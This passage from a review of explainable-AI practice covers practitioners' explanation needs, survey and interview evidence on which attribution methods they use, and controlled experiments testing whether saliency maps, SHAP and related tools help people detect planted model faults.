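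The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted these categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and used the last 24 to add new kinds of question, such as how the system would change over time. The few questions about technical details of the model came from users with a background in AI.

Questions about design are nearly absent from the question bank, probably for two reasons. Someone who uses a finished product can't change the number of layers in its model. Liao and colleagues also built their initial categories around what existing explanation methods could answer, so a question about the number of layers could enter the bank only if an interviewee raised it. *Questioning the AI* is indirect evidence about users because the interviewees were reporting other people's questions. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023)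 also points out this limitation.

The developers' bank keeps many of these questions and adds topics on the model's structure, training, successive versions, and expected behavior. The table groups the bank's four topics on features into one row and lists ways participants looked for answers.

| Topic | Example of a question | How participants looked for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Is the data diverse enough for each class? | Browsing photographs |
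| Performance | Where does the model usually go wrong? | The confusion matrix |
| Features | Which objects might have caused this error? | Saliency maps and comparisons between photographs |
| What if | What would the model predict if the picture changed? | Altering pictures (three participants) |
| Expectations (new) | Is this label really wrong, or acceptable? | Asking specialists or the client |
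| Structure (new) | What is the model's structure? | Asking earlier developers |
| Training (new) | Is the model too large or too small? | Learning curves, the shapes of saliency maps, trying alternatives |
| Iterations (new) | Should I work on the data or the algorithm? | Experience, or retraining and comparing |

The question banks also treat model performance differently. Liao and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly ranked performance last among users' concerns, especially for users without an AI background, whereas developers generally started with the model's errors. *Information That Matters* (2024) adapted the IBM bank for people subject to algorithmic decisions and left out the question of whether a system's performance was good enough, because answering it requires specific knowledge. In the room classifier interviews, the participants' whole task was to answer that question.

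Balayn and colleagues marked the questions they thought had received too little attention. These included whether to work on the data or the algorithm, but not the question about the model's size, which they thought existing explanation methods or other debugging aids could answer. The first question is arguably more important, since it determines what the developer examines next. A saliency map cannot settle it, because the map may show that the model relies on stools but not whether a different network trained on the same photographs would too.

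### Developers who build on language models

These interviews predate current language models, and Balayn and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply beyond images. The closest counterpart for language models is *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who build software with them. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, watched eight change a prompt (the written instructions a program sends to the model), and surveyed 50, including those eight. Half of the interviewees were graduate students, and most of the rest were software engineers in industry. Thirteen of the 16 used closed models, whose weights they could not inspect.

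The study listed 50 questions about prompts, test examples and differences between versions, none of which concerns the network's design. The closest is which model or settings to try after a failure. Only 28 per cent of the developers who rated that question asked it often, and 36 per cent thought help with it would be very useful. For the question of how representative their test examples were, both figures were 90 per cent. Developers rated a question only if the broader task was frequent or help with it would be useful, so these percentages don't describe all 50 respondents. Even so, the contrast suggests that data remains a major concern when developers no longer train the model.

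One developer building an agent to play a video game ran it on several models to see whether the choice affected its behaviour, and later struggled to recall which model an earlier run had used. The experts with the room classifier would have tried several architectures in much the same way. But switching language models changes the architecture, the training data and the weights all at once, so an improvement is even weaker evidence of the architecture's effect.

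Asking the model for its reasons, or reading the reasoning it wrote out, was the closest thing to an explanation method in the study. Of the 50 respondents, 24 per cent often did this, 63 per cent often read the prompt to look for the fault, and 81 per cent often just tried fixes. A model's account of its reasons, like a heatmap, may not be faithful to what the model computed. Liang and colleagues also checked 72 tools, some as recently as October 2026, and found that none of them addressed any of 16 of the 50 questions. One of these 16 was which part of a prompt change had caused an unexpected result. Of the developers who rated that question, 90 per cent said help with it would be very useful.

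The five industry practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) likewise built applications, including banking chatbots and tools that turn plain-language questions into database queries. These developers choose a model whose depth and width were already set by people at the company that trained it. The people who set them could have quite different questions about design.

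## Interviews and surveys across organisations: which methods are used and why

Balayn and colleagues interviewed only people who built image classifiers, and saliency maps were almost the only explanation method they mentioned. Studies of people who work with text, tables and video have found a similar preference for input attribution. Far fewer people use training-data attribution or methods that examine a network's layers, neurons or weights.

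### A survey of 34 users

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people with experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only inherently interpretable models, such as small decision trees, which a person can read without a separate explanation. The main results cover the other 34, who had applied explanation methods to trained models.

Input attribution was the most common choice, with 24 users (70.6 per cent). Ten people had used concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas people recognize, such as stripes or wheels. The researchers include sparse autoencoders in this class. Nine had used counterfactuals, and eight had used explanations based on language models. Four (11.8 per cent) had used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, and three (8.8 per cent) had used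 training-data attribution. No class specifically covers analyses of a network's design, so it is unclear which one a developer who had measured layer saturation would have picked.

The 24 users of input attribution named 16 different techniques, so they agreed much more on the kind of explanation than on the method. Eighteen of the 34 respondents (52.9 per cent) had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1 per cent) because it was popular, and ten (29.4 per cent) because rigorous research backed it. Among the nine who used only interpretable models, six cited rigorous research and five cited ease. The question was about the choice within a class, so the answers may explain why somebody used SHAP instead of integrated gradients, but they don't directly explain why so many people used input attribution.

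Most respondents had more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, twenty wanted to increase trust and eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Half of the respondents intended the explanations for experts outside machine learning, such as doctors.

Fifteen respondents said the method had helped significantly, 11 moderately and five slightly, and one said it hadn't helped at all. Two common difficulties, each reported by 15 respondents, were not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation and explaining the results to end users. Thirteen had trouble fitting the method into their workflow, ten lacked computing resources or data, and nine were unsure how to set the method's parameters. Eight had never checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were correct because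 the explanations matched expectations.

### What so small a sample can support

A confidence interval shows how far a percentage from a sample might be from the true one through chance alone. For a share $\hat p$ among $n$ people, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

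with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. For mechanistic interpretability, $\hat p$ is 4/34 and the interval runs from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. The true share could be one user in twenty or one in four. For input attribution, the interval runs from 53.8 to 83.2 per cent. The two ranges are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the lead of input attribution among people like these respondents.

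However, the formula assumes a random sample, and 24 of the 34 respondents were academics. Only six worked in industry, and the published results don't show which methods those six used. Even if none of them had used mechanistic interpretability, the share in industry could still be up to 39 per cent by the same formula. The question also covered methods that people had either studied or used, so some of the academics may have been researching a method instead of using it to improve a model.

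### What researchers write about and what people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues compared these answers with the topics of their set of 617 research papers. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it was primarily about a given class of method. When they answered 25 of the questions themselves, their answers matched the model's 88 per cent of the time.

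| Class of method | Users (of 34) | Share of users | 95% interval | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | 24 | 70.6% | 54–83% | 18% |
| Concept-based | 10 | 29.4% | 17–46% | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | 11.8% | 5–27% | 19% |
| Training-data attribution | 3 | 8.8% | 3–23% | 2–3% |

The only clear mismatch is that input attribution is much more common among users than among papers. Concept-based methods are about as common in both groups. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 19 per cent of papers, which lies within the interval for users, so these figures don't show that it is less common in use than in research.

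The comparison is also rough, because a respondent could name several classes, while a paper usually has one main subject. The 34 respondents made 67 choices, counting interpretable models. Input attribution accounts for 36 per cent of those choices, still twice its share of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 6 per cent, about a third of its share of the papers. By this measure, researchers write about mechanistic interpretability more than people use it, but four users are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

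A gap between research and use does not necessarily mean that researchers are studying the wrong things. LIME and SHAP have established software, so people can keep using them even if nobody writes new papers about them. Research topics also change quickly and differ between fields. At the machine learning conference ICLR, the share of explainability papers about mechanistic interpretability rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. In 2025, mechanistic interpretability was the subject of 27 per cent of explainability papers at ACL, a conference on language, but only 8 per cent at CVPR, a conference on computer vision. Input attribution was the subject of 9 per cent at ACL and 23 per cent at CVPR.

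### Which methods organisations have deployed

Interviews provide better evidence about industry. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed two groups. About 20 data scientists whose teams did not use explanation methods described what they hoped to get from them, and about 30 people from roughly 20 organisations described what they had actually used. Input attribution was the most common method in the second group, and Shapley values were its most common form. Six of the eight deployments in the paper's summary used input attribution, for tasks such as assessing loans, moderating content and detecting smiles. The other two involved finding small changes to an input that would change the model's output.

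No interviewee had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, though some had studied such methods in research. However, Bhatt and colleagues focused on explanations of single predictions. When they asked what kinds of explanation people used, they gave features, training samples, counterfactuals and natural language as examples, so interviewees had little prompting to mention probes or neurons.

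One organisation used Shapley values to explain credit-risk models to financial institutions. Before a model went into use, risk analysts checked whether it relied on the features a person would use for the same decision. The organisation had also tried LIME, but LIME's explanations often conflicted with people's intuition. For text, the organisation used integrated gradients to show content moderators which word had most influenced the decision to flag a review. It hoped to average Shapley values over many applicants to show, for example, which feature mattered most in refused loans.

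Another organisation, which analysed video of drivers' faces, couldn't do the same with images. Its engineers used heatmaps to check whether a smile detector attended to the mouth. The heatmaps also revealed a spurious correlation in a second model, which was supposed to detect raised cheeks but also attended to the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could study the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames. Averaging each pixel's score across frames would be meaningless, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, whereas a column such as income means the same thing for every applicant and its scores can be averaged.

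Hong and colleagues found more unease about the methods. Many of their 22 interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP to understand individual predictions, but they were generally uncomfortable with the unstable results and with how little they could see of how the methods worked. A data scientist in finance got very different LIME results from run to run. The same person got consistent results from SHAP but still regarded them as estimates. Interviewees also ranked features by their importance to the model as a whole and shared the rankings with colleagues. A consultant found the top features rather obvious and learned more from the fifth or sixth, which might be something the business could influence.

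### What later interviews confirm and change

Later studies have continued to find that input attribution methods are the most used. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 36 people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes, about half of whom worked in industrial automation. The data scientists who favoured explanation methods already used them extensively to trace errors, and they named saliency maps, LIME and Grad-CAM. Others doubted that such methods could handle complex models, and some relied entirely on performance figures and tests of the model's outputs.

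Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, report on 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. They conclude that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME, but their accounts of individual participants link SHAP to five people and LIME to only one. Others used plots, rules or custom dashboards, and the paper's overview lists no standard practice for more than half of the participants. One safety expert suggested that a model's weight matrix might provide additional insight, but did not describe using it that way.

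The evidence is stronger for people who work with text. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people, nine or ten of them in industry (the paper gives both figures). Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. A few also used attention scores, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, or replaced the model with a decision tree. The researchers looked for people with experience of explanation methods, so the figures show which methods these people use, not how many developers use explanation methods at all.

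LIME therefore remained nearly as common as SHAP in this group, despite the complaints about its stability. But 11 of the 15 interviewees said the methods they used were insufficient for their purposes. Some complained about unmaintained software libraries, and others about the computation the methods required. Most of their projects classified text, for example as hate speech or misinformation, which gives an attribution method a single score to explain. A long answer from a large language model consists of many successive predictions, and the interviewees found their usual methods infeasible for models that large. They wanted existing tools to cover text generation as well.

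Ten of these 15 interviewees defined interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. But the methods the interviewees named mostly score the words of an input, and no one named a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

Even experienced text specialists may struggle to choose a method. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks differed, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, which came from formulating the problem, having to investigate it with other people, and the lack of standard practices across teams. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who needed regular help with new methods while they worked. This helps explain why developers stay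 with a familiar method even when they doubt it.

### Explanations for other people

Developers often want an explanation they can show to somebody else. Nearly everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed mentioned the need to gain trust in a model, and many said that persuading colleagues to trust it often came before understanding it themselves. In banks, sales staff wanted to know why the model had refused a loan and what would get it approved. A healthcare data scientist said that a ranking of 200 features was useless to a doctor, and that even a top ten was not very useful if the doctor couldn't act on those features.

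People in these interviews cited regulation more often than respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. A very large proportion of Hong and colleagues' interviewees named compliance as a main reason for wanting explanations, and four of the 14 people in Habiba and colleagues' study described explainability as a legal or regulatory requirement, compared with three of 34 in the survey. The difference may be because most survey respondents were academics, while many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees worked in banking, finance or healthcare.

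Customers also ask for explanations even when no law requires them. Decker and colleagues found that companies selling AI products used explainability to distinguish themselves from competitors as their customers learned more about AI. Some organisations may want little more than the appearance of an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues report that companies sometimes treated explainability as a formality to satisfy their AI principles.

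Even so, explanations seldom reach the people whom a model's decisions affect. Bhatt and colleagues found that most deployments served engineers, who usually used explanations to check a model before release. The data scientists interviewed by Habiba and colleagues might use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal audiences, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 participants found it hard to communicate with people outside their field, as did nearly half of the respondents to the 2026 survey.

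### Giving LIME and SHAP to software developers

A method's popularity doesn't show that newcomers would find it useful. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports three online surveys. In the first, people with a technical background wanted explanations of AI systems about as much as other people did. In the second, 17 people, about half of them computer science students, read a description of LIME and SHAP and saw examples. Weber picked these two methods because they were popular in the literature, so the survey doesn't show which methods the participants would have chosen.

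About half the participants thought the methods helped their understanding, while the others saw no immediate benefit. Two thirds saw no improvement in their ability to judge how far to trust a system. Half of the more experienced participants expected the methods to help somewhat in finding faults and the rest were neutral, while the less experienced participants were uncertain or sceptical.

The third survey tested that expectation on 21 people, 14 of them computer science students. They used LIME and SHAP to check a model that predicts house prices in California. Weber had changed the income figures for a quarter of the areas with expensive houses and swapped the column names for longitude and number of households. After the swap, the explanations showed latitude as very important and longitude as almost irrelevant, which makes little sense for a location. Only two participants found a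 fault using SHAP, and only one using LIME. Yet participants generally felt that they understood the model and found its explanations plausible.

Weber's survey had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show whether LIME and SHAP helped. It suggests that a developer can be satisfied with a popular method and still miss a fault that the method reveals. The same could be true of some of the 26 respondents who told Moshkovitz and colleagues that their method had helped significantly or moderately.

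### Why few people use training-data attribution

Training data attribution finds influential training examples, so it should interest developers, who spend much of their time on training data. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) asked ten practitioners about the method. Six built models, for uses such as healthcare and self-driving cars, and four were end users, including a doctor and people who used chatbots at work. Both groups generally liked the idea, but none of the ten knew the method or had used it.

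Three of the developers said they used standard architectures and spent most of their effort on preparing data. One thought nobody was likely to improve on the existing algorithm for an established problem. Another said the usual way to fix a weakness in a self-driving system was to collect more data. The developers' problems included wrong labels, missing values and data that had changed since training. Koh and Liang's experiment with mislabeled emails suggests that influence scores could help with wrong labels.

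Lack of awareness only partly explains why they weren't using such scores. More than half of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study had favoured influence functions, but only one, an insurer, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers which past customers had most affected the prediction for them. The Hessian calculation took too long for the insurer to give customers an answer. When the insurer let it run anyway, the most influential customers were often outliers who affected the predictions for everyone, rather than the similar drivers it had wanted to find. The formula makes this likely because it multiplies the gradients of two examples, and an unusual driver whom the model fits badly tends to have a large gradient.

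Practitioners also choose methods because ready-made tools are available. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers mostly used existing explanation methods without modifying them. Two used a SHAP library and one looked at attention maps. A method that requires saved checkpoints or several retrained models would be a much larger commitment. Decker and colleagues found that methods for tracing predictions to training data were not yet popular, although their interviewees wanted help with wrong labels and biased data.

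One developer doubted that a single example would be informative in a large dataset and preferred information about whole collections. Many data faults can be found without an explanation method. For example, a check of the data before training can reveal that a program has read dates as whole numbers or put a patient's measurements in the wrong order. Two of the developers said they examined data quality before inspecting the model.

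The participants' interest in training-data attribution is also weak evidence that they would spend days setting it up. They heard about it from researchers who were interested in it, and they could agree that it sounded useful without committing to anything. The doctor liked the idea of seeing similar training cases but already had hardly any time to look at explanations.

### Why input attribution leads

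Good software influences which attribution method people choose. The survey respondents valued methods that were easy to obtain and use, as did the developers studied by Nguyen and colleagues and the data scientists studied by Decker and colleagues. Software explains less fully why input attribution is used more than methods that examine the network, because standard libraries also contain everything a developer needs to build a linear probe. It is harder to decide which layers to probe, collect labels for whatever the probe should detect, and work out what to do with the result. A SHAP library returns a list of features and their scores, so the developer avoids most of these decisions.

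Habit probably helps keep the established methods in use. Nearly half of the survey respondents cited popularity, and Dhaini and colleagues note that the methods their interviewees used were also the most widely used in the research literature. But if people simply followed researchers, concept-based methods should have overtaken input attribution by now, and 24 people would be unlikely to have named 16 different attribution techniques. Habit also doesn't explain how input attribution first became common.

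A better explanation is that input attribution suits the questions practitioners have and the variety of models they use. In Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, data scientists who had no explanation methods wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop and what data to collect. Feature scores address the first two questions directly and give clues about the third. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees was responsible for more than 50 models. For that person, a method such as LIME that works on all of them has an advantage over a probe that somebody must design for each network.

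This advantage is greater where practitioners have to explain models to clients or regulators, especially in finance and healthcare. A loan officer can understand that income counted against an applicant, but would learn nothing useful from hearing that the ninth layer is saturated. Regulators don't necessarily require this kind of explanation, though. Decker and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about what future certification would involve. Some expected authorities to require developers to understand their models in depth, while others expected authorities to test only the outputs, on hidden data. Outside demand also explains only part of the use of input attribution, since engineers are its main users even where nobody else sees the results.

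The fit between input attribution and developers' needs does not fully explain which methods they use, because developers also have questions about network design. The developers in Nguyen and colleagues' study had few such questions, since they took the architecture as given. But most of Hong and colleagues' interviewees wanted better tools for understanding how a neural network makes its predictions. They also constantly compared alternative models, without an established method or common tools for doing so. Decker and colleagues' interviewees specifically lacked explanation methods that could help them choose a network architecture or search for good hyperparameters. Research on explaining the effects of hyperparameters exists, but the interviewees knew explanation methods mainly as tools for finding errors in a finished model. Developers may therefore rarely use methods that examine a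 network's design more because it is hard to turn a measurement into a better design than because they lack interest.

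## Controlled experiments: whether explanations help people find faults

A method can become popular without helping anyone find a fault, because its users rarely know for certain what is wrong with their models. To test whether a method helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether the explanations reveal it. The explanations must differ between the faulty model and a sound one, and the person reading them must notice the difference and act on it. Researchers can check the first condition by computer, but they need human participants to test the second.

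### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They produced maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, from output to input, producing the maps again after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its maps look like the trained network's, they cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

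Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed this randomisation test, since their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients at each layer on the backward pass, and its combination with Grad-CAM both gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model or training data. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a developer who judges maps by eye may prefer a method whose maps hardly depend on the model.

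With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they included the sign of each score, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline the bright parts of a picture tend to stand out whatever the weights are. A developer who displays only the size of the scores therefore loses much of the information that depends on the model.

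In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained the same architecture on them. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape, so an analyst could mistake either map for a real explanation.

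The results discredit some methods but not saliency maps in general, since two of the most common methods passed. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still not show a developer what is wrong with them.

### Which bugs the maps reveal

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in the training data, the model's weights or the images the model received after training. They tested 15 input attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on most of these bugs.

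| Planted bug | How the researchers made it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images | Almost the same map with a right or a wrong label |
| Lost weights | Randomised the weights of a trained VGG network | No change with guided backpropagation and similar methods |
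| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects | Maps that often looked normal |

The maps did best on the spurious correlation. The network had clearly learned it, because it sorted pictures of empty skies and forests into "bird" and "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers compared each map with a reference map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. The 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This reference took into account which parts of the background the method had highlighted when no animal was present. With a stricter reference that covered the whole background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1.

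Training on wrong labels barely changed the attribution maps. The researchers compared an image's map from a network trained with its correct label to its map from a network trained with the wrong one, and found similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This is not surprising, because input attribution scores the parts of an image, and the label is not part of the image. Training-data attribution is better suited to finding wrong labels. In an additional test, the researchers ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss, and on average had to check 11 per cent of the training set to reach a mislabeled image. They tried only 50 images and warned that the method needed much more testing.

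The lost weights were a fault in what the network had learned rather than in its design. The experiment therefore can't show whether any method would help a developer recognize a structural bug, such as too many layers.

### What 54 testers relied on

In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The testers came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and saliency maps, then used a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") to rate whether the model was ready for sale.

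The testers firmly rejected models with a randomised last layer, models trained on random labels, and models faced with breeds they had not learned. But they mostly cited the models' wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps, so they could have rejected these models without seeing any explanation.

The model with a spurious correlation was a better test of the maps. The researchers had given each breed its own background in training, such as canyons for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and tested the model on pictures with the same backgrounds. It could therefore label the dogs correctly for the wrong reason. These were the average ratings:

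| Maps shown | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The researchers concluded that the testers failed to identify defective models using attributions, but the table shows better results for gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, with ratings falling by more than one and a half points when the model relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, testers rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. For every method, most testers noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

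Everyone saw maps, and the odd backgrounds were also visible in the photographs, so the maps' effect can't be separated from that of the photographs. People may have relied on labels because most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard and could judge the labels themselves. A developer without medical training can't tell whether a model has labeled an X-ray correctly and may have to rely more on the explanation.

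### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers knew about the backgrounds before they looked at the maps, but a developer usually doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and she has no reason to suspect this.

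The researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis in knees and to recognize breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they took images that it had not assigned to that class, added the signal and counted how many changed to the class:

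$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label is } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{label is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. The researchers treated a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can collect X-rays that have one and look at their saliency maps. The maps of faulty models did highlight the tag. The trouble is that the maps of sound models did too. These are the scores for gradient saliency, where 1 would mean that the map highlights only the tag:

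| Images with a tag | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. The engineer would learn more by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how many labels change, as the researchers did to establish which models were faulty. Once a developer has a specific suspicion, this test is often as easy as producing a map, and it measures the effect on the output. The maps did even worse with the blurred background. The four attribution methods scored between 0.13 and 0.35 for faulty models, even on images that contained the blur.

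An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. The researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such images and found that they differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 for gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. But an engineer with one model has no sound model to compare it with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag. The researchers concluded that she would not discover the fault from the maps.

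Other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how sensitive a class score is to an idea that the user illustrates with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur, and it didn't falsely flag sound models. But when they tested only for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to reveal the problem. Influence functions returned mostly tagged training images if the test image had a tag, so the user again had to start with the right image.

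The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned half of the participants in the experimental conditions about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others.

 These were the median ratings of the faulty model:

| Shown with the model's labels | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
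| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating by one point, so that people were undecided about it instead of recommending it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. Influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general rather than better at recognizing the fault. The study is weak evidence about developers because only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

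*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for this ability that works for every type of explanation. The score can show that an explanation contains signs of the fault, but not that a person would notice them.

Finding a misleading feature depends as much on whether it appears in the images a developer examines as on whether anyone suspects it. Developers can notice stools in the map of a misclassified kitchen without suspecting them beforehand. Developers who start with a model's errors therefore have a fair chance of finding faults of this kind, but a hospital tag that makes the model's predictions correct during testing gives them no errors to examine.

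### Misreading SHAP and additive models

Explanations of models trained on tables should be easier to read than heatmaps, because the columns have names. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with the data, the model and one of two tools.

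Five of the 11 used SHAP to explain a collection of decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to read directly. It adds up one curve per feature,

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

so a person can plot the curve for age and see how the score changes with it. Neither model was a neural network, so the results concern how people read the explanations, not how well the methods work on deep learning models.

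The researchers had built in six common problems and asked a question related to each:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data is from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 |
| A few misclassified people are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 |
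| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 |

People again did much better when the question pointed to the fault. The researchers had asked directly whether the model would work on current data, and almost everyone noticed that problem. For the duplicated employers, they asked only how type of work related to income.

The missing ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38, which both tools displayed. One participant accepted the spike because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a separate statistical test and took the matching result as confirmation, although the test used the same faulty data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used, so a method's popularity can make people less critical of it.

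Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid attention to the content. But they were no more likely to express suspicion of the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. About two thirds of participants across all groups considered it ready.

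Only 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe the score axis in the charts for single predictions, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the other charts. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less effort than users of SHAP. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the charts more accurately, and they were less willing to deploy the model.

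Neither part of the study had a group without a tool, so the study shows that people misread explanations but not whether they would have done better without them.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

A developer who doubts one explanation can produce another with a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

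The interviewees didn't expect the scores themselves to match, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to the refusal of a loan and another in which it counted against the refusal. The researchers turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

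$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

If LIME ranks income, debt and age highest for an applicant, and SHAP ranks debt, income and employment highest, they share two of three features, so their agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, counts only features in the same position, so here it is zero.

The researchers compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 over single pixels. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers drew enough samples for the scores to stabilize.

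Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as in the earlier example with two inputs. On tabular data, gradient saliency consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A developer can resolve this kind of disagreement by deciding which quantity to measure.

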